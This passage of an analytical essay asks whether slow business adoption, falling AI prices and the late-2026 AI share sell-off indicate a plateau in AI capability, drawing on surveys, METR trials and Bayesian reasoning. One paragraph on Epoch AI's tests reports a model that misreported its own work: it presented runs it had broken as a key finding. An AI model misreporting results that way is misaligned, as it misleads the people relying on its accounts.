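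Much of what a company knows is in old databases, private messages and employees' heads. Appel and colleagues studied businesses that connect their own software directly to Claude and concluded that complex uses depend on giving the model the right context. Some firms must therefore do costly work on their data before AI is much use to them. Price seemed to matter less, since the tasks businesses used Claude for most tended to cost more than the ones they used it for least.

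Missing context can be a problem of adoption or of capability, depending partly on how the terms are defined. A new employee also starts out knowing nothing about the company, but learns by asking colleagues, reading old files and remembering corrections. If a model fails because nobody gave it access to the files, the obstacle is integration. If it has the files and still can't work out which of three contradictory spreadsheets is current, it lacks an ability that a competent employee has. Many reports of failed AI projects don't separate these cases, which makes the reports hard to use as evidence about capability.

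### Electric motors and the reorganisation of work

The best-known historical study of slow adoption is "The Dynamo and the Computer", which the economic historian Paul David published in 1990. Economists at the time were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity, and David compared computers to electric motors. Thomas Edison's first central power stations opened in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not reach half until the early 1920s.

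In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines, so the layout of the building depended on the shafts. Many early adopters of electricity replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept everything else, which saved some fuel but brought few other benefits. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then build light, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But owners of old factories in good condition had little reason to demolish them, and engineers and architects needed years to learn to design the new kind. By David's calculation, the growth of electric motors accounts statistically for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s.

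The 5% figure in 1899 did not mean that electric motors did not work or had stopped improving. The delay was partly organisational, but electricity also became cheaper over those decades, so some owners were sensible to wait.

Most firms that use AI today have added it to their existing way of working rather than reorganising around it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 57% of firms using AI do so in three or fewer business functions, and that 66% use it only to assist with tasks that people still do. Just 2% reported cutting jobs because of AI. A review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that AI raised output by 20% to 60% in controlled trials and by 15% to 30% in field experiments, and generally by less when researchers observed its introduction in ordinary workplaces. It also found that conventional companies often changed little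 about how they were organised, even when individual employees became more productive.

"The Productivity J-Curve" (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains how this kind of delay distorts productivity statistics. A new general-purpose technology requires investment in redesigned processes, staff training and other things that official statistics mostly miss. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a week, and their firm moves ten of them to redesigning the work around AI. The firm now makes 90 units with the same 100 workers, so measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the redesign is valuable. When the ten return to production, the 100 workers make 120 units. Measured productivity jumps, and slightly overstates the improvement because the statistics never counted the redesign as an investment. The dip and later rise form a J on a chart. The three economists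 adjusted American figures for uncounted investment connected with computers, and estimated that productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official level.

People can use the J-curve to excuse any disappointing result as the bottom of the J. But the theory also predicts that firms in the dip are spending heavily on training and redesign, which others can check. If a firm bought chatbot subscriptions, changed nothing else and saw no benefit, the theory gives no reason to expect later gains.

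### Impact is capability times adoption

Economists often describe the spread of a technology with an S-shaped curve. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, a model of how rapid AI adoption might cause an economic crisis, uses the standard logistic form:

d(t) = D ÷ (1 + e^(−κ(t − t₀)))

Here d is the share of the tasks AI can do that firms use it for, D is the ceiling on that share, t₀ is the date when adoption is growing fastest, and κ (kappa) sets the speed. Adoption takes about 4.4 ÷ κ years to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, which is about 4.4 years if κ is 1 and about 29 years if κ is 0.15.

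Realised impact is then

impact = share of tasks AI can do × share of those tasks handed to it.

Suppose AI can do 20% of the tasks in an economy and firms use it for a tenth of those, so it does 2% of all tasks. The table shows three ways the next few years could go.

| | Tasks AI can do | Share of those handed over | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Capability triples, adoption rate holds | 60% | 10% | 6% |
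| Capability frozen, adoption grows | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Capability triples, nobody uses the new abilities yet | 60% | 3.3% | 2% |

Impact grows most in the case where capability stays the same. The last row is perhaps the most realistic for the first months after a breakthrough, because a task AI has only just become able to do starts with no adoption. Capability has tripled in that row, but economic statistics would show no effect. Inferring capability from observed impact therefore also requires measuring how much of that capability people are using.

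The formula simplifies by treating all tasks as equally valuable and the two shares as independent. But better models usually need less checking, which encourages adoption, so usage figures are some evidence about capability, though not much.

### Business surveys and usage records

Official surveys are the most representative evidence on adoption. The Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function. In the period ending 3 May 2026, 19.8% said yes. The share was nearly 40% in the information sector, about 34% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail. Use among firms with at least 20 employees had risen since December, while use among smaller firms had not changed significantly.

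Survey estimates of adoption depend heavily on how the question is worded and who answers it. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", which could exclude a firm that used it for emails or accounts (Federal Reserve, 2026). Part of any jump between the old series and the new one therefore comes from the rewording. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, but that about 41% of individuals were using generative AI for work that November. These figures can both be right, because large firms employ many people and some employees use AI without their employer's involvement. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weighting firms by employment raises the share from 18% to 32%.

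Firms have become good at predicting their own AI adoption. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis found in a July 2026 paper, reported by TechInformed, that just over 20% of firms expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months. Just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026. Managers therefore seem to be following plans more than reacting to each model release. The surveys are almost no guide to capability, because they count both a firm that drafts one email with an old model and one that has automated its accounts as users.

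Usage records measure depth of adoption better than yes-or-no surveys do. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied organisations that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for large employers. It linked account records to job titles, automatic classifications of messages, and the finances of public companies. The number of output tokens (the fragments of words that a model generates) rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that had already adopted by June 2025, it rose about fourfold, so roughly half of the growth came from existing customers using the product more, which a yes-or-no survey would have missed.

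The customers in this study are unusual. The median public company that had adopted the product had revenue of about $2.3 billion, compared with $210 million for the median non-adopter, and adopters had also tended to invest more in their organisation and research before adopting. This fits the view that AI needs other investments around it, although the researchers warn against treating their correlations as causal. The researchers all work for OpenAI or did the study as its paid contractors. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of useful work, because the count rises when a model writes longer answers.

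In early 2026, use accelerated at the same time among organisations that had joined at different dates. If customers were only learning from experience, those that joined earlier should have accelerated earlier. A shared cause is more likely. Better models are an obvious candidate, but new product features or a rise in enthusiasm among managers could have had the same effect.

### Two widely cited results from 2025

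In July 2025 Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab, published a report that became famous for the claim that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) cites the report's finding that 5% of integrated pilots were earning millions while most had no measurable effect on profit or loss. According to PPC Land's *MIT reveals 95% of GenAI initiatives fail*, the researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences. They blamed a "learning gap", meaning that most of the systems did not remember feedback or adapt to their setting.

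The widely cited 95% figure is weaker evidence than it may seem. It came from a small, non-random sample, and a project can save employees time without changing profits that quickly. The figure also depends on which organisations are counted. The NANDA researchers estimated that 60% of organisations had considered specialised AI tools, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into full use. So a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot put a tool into full use, which is not obviously bad for new corporate software.

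The report's evidence that AI models are weak is partly contradictory. The Law Gazette highlights the report's example of a corporate lawyer who preferred a $20-a-month chatbot to the $50,000 contract-analysis tool her organisation had installed. The expensive tool would count as a failed AI project, but the lawyer had rejected it in favour of other AI. The learning gap, however, was a real limitation of the systems companies were buying in 2025, and the sceptics were justified in citing it.

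METR's trial that year had a much stronger design. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Beforehand, they expected AI to make them 24% faster. It made them 19% slower, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. Chen cites the trial as a sign of how much time integration and checking can take.

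The result held for early-2025 models in conditions that favoured the humans, who had years of experience with the code. It does not show that AI slowed programmers in general, much less that capability had stalled. Its more lasting lesson is that surveys asking employees how much time AI saves them deserve little trust if people can be wrong about whether a tool speeds them up.

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) examined one reason for the gap between test scores and useful work. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 coding tasks without human help. Its code passed all the human-written tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the work that METR reviewed was good enough to merge as submitted. Problems included missing documentation and inadequate tests. Even the code that passed needed an estimated 20 to 30 minutes of repair, about a third of the time a person would have taken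 to do the whole task.

METR then repeated the trial with newer tools and published early results in February 2026. Returning programmers were about 18% faster with AI, though the margin of error ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were about 4% faster, again with a wide margin. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger, because AI use had become so common in this group that programmers were increasingly damaging the experiment by refusing to take part, or holding back tasks, if they might have to work without it.

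### When the shortfall is real

People sometimes keep doing work themselves because AI can't do it well enough. Epoch AI tested this on its own work, where it could supply the context and lawsuits and procurement weren't concerns. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Staff graded the results against the criteria they would apply to an employee. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. The newer models that Hong tried in November also fell short.

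Models that score 65% may have met the easier criteria, so the score does not mean that two-thirds of the job is ready for automation. Some of the mistakes were serious. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An editor might notice a cluttered chart at a glance, but catching that error requires someone who understands the experiment, so checking is difficult where the model is weakest.

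Partial success can also hide rapid progress. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently 90% of the time. It meets all ten in only 35% of attempts. If it improves to 99% on each, it meets all ten in 90% of attempts, and an employer who had reasonably refused to hand over the task may now agree. This has already happened once at Epoch AI, which dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Its staff now partly automate that step.

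Other tests show the same shortfall beyond one small organisation. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis released a test built from office projects that last several weeks, with information scattered across messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model then available, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on just 3% of the 91 tasks. The model had the files, so missing data can't be the whole explanation. The 3% figure is probably out of date, since newer models have appeared and the Remote Labor Index more than doubled between July and November. But Mollick's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), which calls Anthropic's November model "almost" artificial general intelligence, still reports that it fell well behind people on parts of many tasks.

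Weak adoption can indicate that AI's ability is limited, as sceptics suspect, but it does not show that ability has stopped growing. A model could improve every month for two years and still fall just short of the standard an employer needs.

### Decades or years

In his slides, Narayanan says AI will transform society "over decades." He and Kapoor take electrification as their model.

Early figures suggest that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did. By September 2025, 40% of American employees reported using AI at work, double the share two years earlier. Appel and colleagues calculate that the internet took about five years to reach the level of adoption AI reached in two, and that personal computers took twenty years to spread from their first enthusiasts to most American homes. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count at least 700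 million weekly users of leading AI systems, although they think adoption remains below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. AI has spread quickly partly because it runs on phones, computers and networks that people already have, whereas factory owners had no comparable equipment in place when they adopted electricity.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that using a technology occasionally is different from depending on it. They cite an August 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The distinction is a good one, but the fourfold growth among existing ChatGPT Enterprise customers suggests that depth of use is now increasing quickly too, at least in large companies.

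The logistic formula gives a rough check on their forecast. Allen finds that the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. On a logistic curve, growth that fast implies that κ is at least 0.52, so adoption would take at most eight and a half years to go from a tenth to nine-tenths of its ceiling. If the ceiling is 80% of firms, the slower rise from about 18% around the end of 2025 to 19.8% in May 2026 would imply about thirteen years. Both estimates are crude, and a small survey error would change the second one a lot. They also count any use of AI at all, whereas the reorganisation that David described came long after factories bought their first motors. Everything measured so far is compatible with basic adoption taking a decade or so and full reorganisation taking several decades.

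The 69-year gap between two forecasts in a large survey of AI researchers should not count as expert support for slow adoption. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, give the survey's median dates as 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They attribute the later date to the need for economic deployment as well as capability, but respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption" for both questions. The gap more likely reflects how differently people answer when asked about tasks and about whole occupations.

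*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies. Logistic adoption curves support this point, since they all start slowly, whether adoption will take five years or fifty. Unlike past technologies, a capable AI system can also help with its own adoption by cleaning up a company's data, connecting old software and training staff, which are some of the jobs that now hold adoption back. How much this will shorten the delay is unknown, but it will help least where the obstacle is a law or a regulator's demand for years of evidence.

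Adoption speed will differ so much between fields that a single date for the whole economy has little meaning. Hospitals and courts could easily take decades. Software companies can check much of AI's output automatically and change how they work without asking permission. AI developers are software companies themselves, and they have the least reason to wait.

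## Why revenue can disappoint and AI shares can fall while capability rises

An AI developer's revenue is the price per unit of AI times the number of units customers use. Slow adoption limits use, and technical progress pushes down the price, because each advance makes the previous level of ability cheaper to supply. Share prices are even less closely tied to the technology, since they also depend on expectations, interest rates and debt.

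### Price times use

The price of a given level of AI ability is falling about thirteenfold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell by about 47% a quarter. In early 2025, one of OpenAI's reasoning models needed about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

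A developer that kept selling the same level of ability at the market price would need thirteen times as much use after a year to keep its revenue from falling. Even if use grew tenfold, revenue would fall by more than a fifth.

The exact rate of price decline is uncertain. Epoch AI's full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), dates the trend from 2023, and the evidence for earlier years is coarser. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of five to ten times a year. It also cites earlier work in which the annual fall was more than 24-fold on one set of mathematics problems and only about threefold on another. Sales volume can hardly grow fast enough to offset even a fivefold annual fall in price.

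ChatGPT Enterprise use grew sevenfold over the nine months to March 2026, but with falling prices, that growth could have brought in almost no extra revenue. Nine months of price cuts at Epoch AI's average rate would leave prices at 15% of their starting level, so sevenfold use would raise the total bill by about 4%. Existing customers' use rose only fourfold, so their bill would have shrunk by 40%. This calculation illustrates the effect of falling prices rather than estimating OpenAI's revenue, because OpenAI sets its own prices and its customers moved to better models.

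Whether cheaper AI earns developers more or less depends on how strongly customers respond to price, which economists call the elasticity of demand (ε). If that response is constant, a thirteenfold price fall multiplies revenue by

13^(ε − 1).

Revenue stays level if ε is 1. It rises by 67% if ε is 1.2 and falls by 40% if ε is 0.8.

The obstacles to adoption lower ε. Suppose a legal brief takes $10 of computing to produce and $200 of a lawyer's time to check. Making the computing free would cut the total by less than 5%, so a firm would have little reason to order more briefs. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article similarly suggested that the full price of finished work, including retries and human approval, falls much more slowly than the price of passing a test.

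Developers counter falling prices mainly by releasing better models. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached level of capability falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. One possible reason, they suggest, is that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. A plateau would hurt revenue because developers would have nothing new to charge a premium for. Rapid progress by several rivals at once can also hurt revenue, because each premium lasts for less time.

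Competition also determines who keeps the benefit. Suppose a task is worth $10 to a customer and costs $1 to run. The only company able to do it might charge $8. If three rivals match its model and the price drops to $1.20, revenue from the same work falls by 85%. The work is as valuable as before, but the customer now keeps $8.80 of its value instead of $2.

Investors may be subsidizing some of the fall in AI prices. Another reader, Nils Lehr, asked Roodman and Bye how they accounted for developers' losses, since a company with generous backers can sell below cost. If subsidies explain much of the fall, a bust could make AI more expensive without making any model worse.

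AI revenue has grown very fast so far. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put revenue per employee in May 2026 at roughly $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI, more than at any other technology company on the Forbes list of 2,000 large public companies. That measure leaves out the cost of compute, so a company with high revenue per employee can still lose money. People who call AI revenue disappointing usually mean that it falls short of what the industry has promised to spend, not that it is shrinking.

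### What moves a share price

A share is a claim on a company's profits, and for AI companies most of those profits are years away. The simplest textbook formula for the value of a company whose profits grow steadily is

value = next year's profit ÷ (r − g)

where r is the yearly return investors demand and g is the growth rate they expect. A company that expects $10 billion of profit, with r at 9% and g at 5%, is worth $250 billion. If interest rates rise and investors demand 10%, its value drops to $200 billion. It also drops to $200 billion if r stays put and investors trim their growth forecast from 5% to 4%. Next year's profit is the same in every case, and someone who sees only the share price can't tell a change in interest rates from a change in expected growth.

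Investors can lower their growth forecasts for an AI company without losing faith in the technology. They may expect more competition, or a local ban on new data centres. A company's shares can also fall after its revenue doubles, if investors had bought them expecting revenue to triple.

Debt magnifies these swings. If a company owns $100 billion of data centres and owes $80 billion, its shareholders' stake is worth $20 billion. A 10% fall in the value of the data centres cuts that stake in half. This may partly explain why CoreWeave's shares fell more than Nvidia's, since CoreWeave borrowed heavily to buy the chips it rents out. According to Marcus, CoreWeave's shares fell 54% in the six months to mid-November 2026, while Nvidia's fell 29%.

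### Two earlier crashes

After the dotcom boom, the Nasdaq fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, but internet traffic kept growing. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studied the growth of the internet, estimated that monthly traffic on the main American networks roughly quadrupled between the end of 2000 and the end of 2002, from 20,000–35,000 terabytes to 80,000–140,000.

Telecoms companies lost money on that growth because they had expected far more. In the late 1990s, executives at the network operator WorldCom helped spread a popular claim that traffic doubled every 100 days. That would be about a twelvefold rise each year, but the true figure was closer to twofold. Companies borrowed to lay cable for the traffic they expected. Meanwhile, engineers learned to send many colours of light down a single fibre, which multiplied the capacity of cables already in the ground. This better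 technology worsened the glut of capacity and pushed prices down further. Global Crossing, which had built an undersea network, went bankrupt in January 2002, and WorldCom followed in July after an accounting fraud came to light.

The internet precedent is mainly evidence that shares can collapse while a technology spreads, because traffic measures use. It is weaker evidence about frontier capability, which may depend more on steady new investment than internet traffic did.

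Nvidia's fall in January 2025 is a better example because a technical success set it off. R1, a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model and said that model's final training run cost less than $6 million. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company at that time. Investors feared that developers would buy fewer chips if good models needed so little computing.

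Anyone who used Nvidia's share price to measure AI progress that day would have mistaken an advance for a setback. The advance was mostly in cost, since R1 did not clearly beat the best American models. But the best models also kept improving, and OpenAI released the stronger o3 in April. Nvidia's shares passed their old record by the end of June. The sellers had some reason to worry, because cheaper training could have reduced demand for chips, but developers found uses for all the chips they could get.

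### The fall of October and November 2026

Nvidia and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, both reached record highs on 6 October 2026. By 20 November the S&P 500 had fallen 11.6%, the Nasdaq 17.9% and Nvidia 47.5%, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). Nvidia had lost more than $2.5 trillion in market value.

The first very bad day came on 5 November, just after the midterm elections. *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) reports that stocks lost $3 trillion in value that day amid fears that newly elected Democratic governors would pause data-centre construction. The S&P 500 dropped 4.4%. The Nasdaq entered a correction, a fall of more than 10% from a recent high, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026).

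Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, stepped down on 12 November over a personal scandal that raised national-security questions. On 16 November Nvidia's shares fell another 4%, and other chipmakers' shares also fell. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026) adds that traders thought the Federal Reserve was nearly certain to raise interest rates in December.

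Nvidia's shares fell despite good results. The company reported that quarterly revenue had risen 103% from a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation*, 2026), and it raised its revenue forecast for 2027. On 19 November Anthropic went public in the largest initial public offering ever. The next day Nvidia fell 13.8%, the Nasdaq 5.3% and the S&P 500 3.7%. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.30, below the previous day's peak of $115.10 but above the $83 offering price.

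Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, apparently at President Trump's urging (Huamani and Madhani, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, 2026). Nvidia's shares jumped more than 30% at first (Global Times, *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO with immediate effect*, 2026). Two days later, AI shares were falling again as new figures showed that inflation remained high (Associated Press, *AI rout drags Wall Street lower as S&P 500 slumps*, 2026). As of 28 November, Nvidia was down 26% for the month.

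### Which explanation fits

The reports offer several causes for the fall, and the evidence doesn't support them equally.

Interest rates probably hurt AI shares over the autumn as a whole. A ten-year American government bond yielded about 5% in November, so investors could earn a decent return without waiting for distant AI profits. But rates do not explain the plunge on 20 November. Troise and Veiga (2026), in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, note that the ten-year yield fell that day from 5.04% to 4.93%, which by itself should have helped shares. Investors were selling AI shares in particular, since most companies outside technology gained that day, including the maker of Cheerios.

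Huang's departure clearly hurt Nvidia. His return at first raised the price of Nvidia, the most important AI share, by almost a third, although a boardroom decision does not change what any model can do. The scandal can't explain the whole fall, because large-scale selling began before he resigned and other chipmakers fell too. The scandal may still have contributed to their fall, because a new chief executive might have cut Nvidia's loans to its customers and its investments in them.

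Doubt about spending is the most widely supported explanation. Troise and Veiga attribute the market's weakness partly to worry that heavy spending and high valuations were unjustified, and Bomey mentions tightening credit. Stringham (2026), who runs a business that helps companies use AI, reports Bank of America's November survey of fund managers in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*. The share who thought companies were overinvesting in AI exceeded the share who disagreed by a record 38 percentage points, and 52% expected at least one of the largest builders of AI infrastructure to announce a spending cut within six months. Price cuts add to the worry about spending because a developer that has to charge less each year has less money for data centres.

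A fund manager can think there is too much investment in AI and still expect models to keep improving, because overinvestment is a judgement about returns. The closest thing to a technical explanation came from David Kelly of J.P. Morgan Asset Management, who told reporters on 16 November that there were "a lot of technology doubts right now". He was urging investors to diversify their AI holdings, and he could as easily have meant doubts about technology shares as doubts about the technology itself.

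The models do not appear to have stalled. GPT-6.2 Astra, which got a perfect score on the adapted setup of ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 41% on the Remote Labor Index, both came out in November. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz (2026) returned from a holiday to find that the market had plunged and that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers dates from 1859 and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

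A proof is good evidence in a month like that because a computer can check it, and its validity doesn't depend on sentiment. But it is narrow evidence, because mathematics is one of the fields where current training methods work best. Developers had also trained these models before the worst of the selling, so the results are much better evidence about whether capability had already stalled than about how a shortage of money would affect it later.

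### The sell-off in September

The smaller fall in September came after AI executives called for slower development, so investors may have sold this time because they thought developers might slow down on purpose. A developer that delays its next model also delays the premium it could charge for it.

Timing alone is weak evidence of cause, though, and shares often fall for reasons reporters never identify. Nvidia and the S&P 500 set records on 6 October, so whatever investors feared had stopped holding down prices within weeks. Perhaps investors decided the executives would not act on their proposals.

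If developers agreed to slow down and kept to the agreement, a fall in AI shares could correctly predict a plateau. But developers would have chosen this plateau, and they could reverse it much faster than they could get past a technical limit. The September proposals are therefore weak evidence that AI had run out of room to improve.

### What Marcus and Zitron argue

Marcus has warned since August 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud. In his post of 13 November 2026, he restates the reason: developers train similar systems on similar data, so none can keep a lead, and price wars reduce their profits. He adds that training is getting more expensive and that many smaller companies depended on Nvidia's willingness to finance them.

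Much of this has held up. Prices have fallen steeply, and lasting profits are still hard to find. He admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. Revenue grew far more than the word "dud" would suggest, but a company can lose money even when its sales are high.

This financial case doesn't require a plateau. If rivals keep matching the leader as it improves, capability rises across the industry and profits still vanish. Marcus says nearly the same thing when he grants that models may be improving but that "they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions being invested". Someone could accept that claim and still expect AI to become much more dangerous.

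Marcus's separate technical claims have weaker support. He says that language models are unreliable, and cites studies that found little return on companies' AI spending. Models are less reliable than their best scores suggest, but returns also depend on whether a company reorganises its work, so tests that repeat the same task many times would be better evidence. He also says that the systems follow instructions poorly, but gives no measurement. He mentions companies that rehire people after replacing them with AI, including the payments company Klarna, whose chief executive admitted in 2025 that it had gone too far. This is a fair criticism of what Klarna could do with the models of the time, but weak evidence about those of late 2026. Marcus also suggests that AI-written code might have caused a large Microsoft outage that month. Microsoft said that AI was not the cause, the Associated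 Press reported.

Three days later Marcus (2026), in *Game over, man*, concluded that the bubble had burst. He again cited Nvidia's role as the industry's banker, the lack of profits and the political mood after the elections. He doubted that Anthropic could easily sell its shares in such a market, but the sale went ahead and broke the record. In the earlier post he had guessed that the company would be lucky to reach a valuation of $1.5 trillion. That was a good guess, because the offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.45 trillion if it was worth just over $2 trillion at its first-day peak.

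*AI Is Slowing Down* (Zitron, 2026) opens with an argument about money, although its title suggests one about capability. Ed Zitron, a technology writer and one of the industry's harshest critics, published it in June, before the fall in AI shares. He calculates that the industry needs at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to survive. He counts 190 gigawatts of planned data centres, measured by the electrical power they would draw, and cites Huang's estimate that each gigawatt costs $80 billion to $100 billion. From this he derives a total cost of $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion.

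The multiplication is wrong and understates his own case. At Huang's prices, 190 gigawatts would cost between $15.2 trillion and $19 trillion. But Huang sells the most expensive parts of a data centre, and Epoch AI puts the up-front cost at about $38 billion a gigawatt, which would make the total $7.2 trillion. Builders also announce far more data centres than they finish. The cost is huge under any of these assumptions, but the range is too wide to support a precise deadline for the industry's survival.

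Zitron's evidence on borrowing is better. He estimates that lenders were issuing barely $250 billion of data-centre debt a year, while the plans required $500 billion to $1 trillion. He cites a report that banks feared they might "choke" on the loans. Even Google was selling $85 billion of new shares, which the economist Paul Kedrosky took as a sign that debt was getting harder to find. Three customers accounted for 54% of Nvidia's revenue. Anthropic had committed about $375 billion to compute and chips, and Zitron says it must reach its projected $174 billion of yearly revenue by 2029 to pay for them. These conditions made a sharp fall more likely, and Zitron deserves some credit for setting them out five months early.

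Financial figures don't measure what models can do. Zitron calls the industry's products mediocre, but that is a technical judgement that needs tests to support it. If readers took his essay's title as a forecast about capability, it was a poor one. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% that spring to 99.95% within three months of the essay.

### How much a crash should change the estimate

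Bayes' rule, introduced earlier, can show how much the 2026 fall in AI shares should count as evidence of a plateau. The numbers here are again invented. Suppose someone begins with a 10% chance that frontier capability has hit a plateau, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a crash in AI shares within a given year is 60% likely if there is a plateau and 15% likely if there is none.

The 15% has some basis in market prices. In 2024, options on Nvidia's shares implied annual volatility of about 60%, which corresponds to roughly a 15% chance of the shares losing more than half their value within twelve months. They had already done so in 2018 and again in 2022. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while the shares were still falling. The fall to 20 November 2026 was also close to half.

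On these numbers, a crash is four times as likely with a plateau as without one, so seeing a crash raises the odds of a plateau from 1 to 9 (a 10% chance) to 4 to 9 (31%). Roughly tripling one's estimate after a crash is therefore reasonable, but a plateau is still less likely than not.

The estimated chance of a plateau given a crash depends heavily on the assumed 15% chance of a crash if there is no plateau. Option prices cover every cause of a crash, including a plateau, so if 15% is the overall chance, the chance without a plateau has to be about 10%, and the estimate rises to 40%. But in autumn 2026 companies had borrowed heavily, voters had turned against data centres, interest rates were high, and the most important company in the industry had lost its chief executive. Under those conditions, 30% seems easier to defend than 15%, and it lowers the estimate to 18%.

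The models and proofs from those weeks are direct evidence. If they were ten times more likely without a plateau than with one, the odds of a plateau fall by a factor of ten.

| Chance of a crash without a plateau | Chance of a plateau after the crash | After the capability results as well |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 6% |
| 15% | 31% | 4% |
| 30% | 18% | 2% |

Ten is a cautious figure because progress may have stopped just after developers finished these models, and because the results may overstate AI's ability by concentrating on work that a computer can check. The calculation also assumes that the crash and the capability results are separate evidence. If investors had sold because a new model did badly on tests, including both the sale and the test scores would count the same news twice.

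If that autumn's models had instead made no progress on tests with plenty of room for improvement, and such results were ten times as likely under a plateau, the middle row would end at 82% rather than 4%, even with the same fall in share prices.

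## How far an investment bust would slow capability

An investment bust would slow research by slowing the growth of AI companies' compute. If lenders charged more or investors refused to buy new shares, the companies would order fewer chips and start fewer data centres. Researchers would then run fewer or smaller experiments and find improvements less often.

An investment bust would cut experiments most, because they use most research compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research compute for the final training runs behind its products. A developer short of chips could still do one big training run, but it would have tested fewer ideas for that run beforehand.

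Worldwide AI debt issuance fell 80%, from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on data-centre finance (Parekh, 2026). Yet Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent a record $210 billion on capital projects between July and September, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their combined spending plans for the year barely changed. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. These figures predate the worst selling in November, so they can't show how the four companies responded to it.

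Even a sharp cut in investment would take time to affect AI research. In the exchange on Todd's newsletter, one side argued that past investment has already "baked in" much of the coming growth in compute, so a cut today might have no effect for a couple of years. The other side found this persuasive and became less worried that falling investment and slowing progress would make each other worse.

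### A model of compute and time horizon

The most explicit attempt to turn a compute slowdown into a capability slowdown comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their model has two equations. The first is

Y = F(A × C)

where Y is METR's 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Doubling A lets a developer get as much out of its chips as it could previously have got from twice as many. F is the function that turns this "effective compute" into a time horizon.

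The second equation describes how fast algorithms improve:

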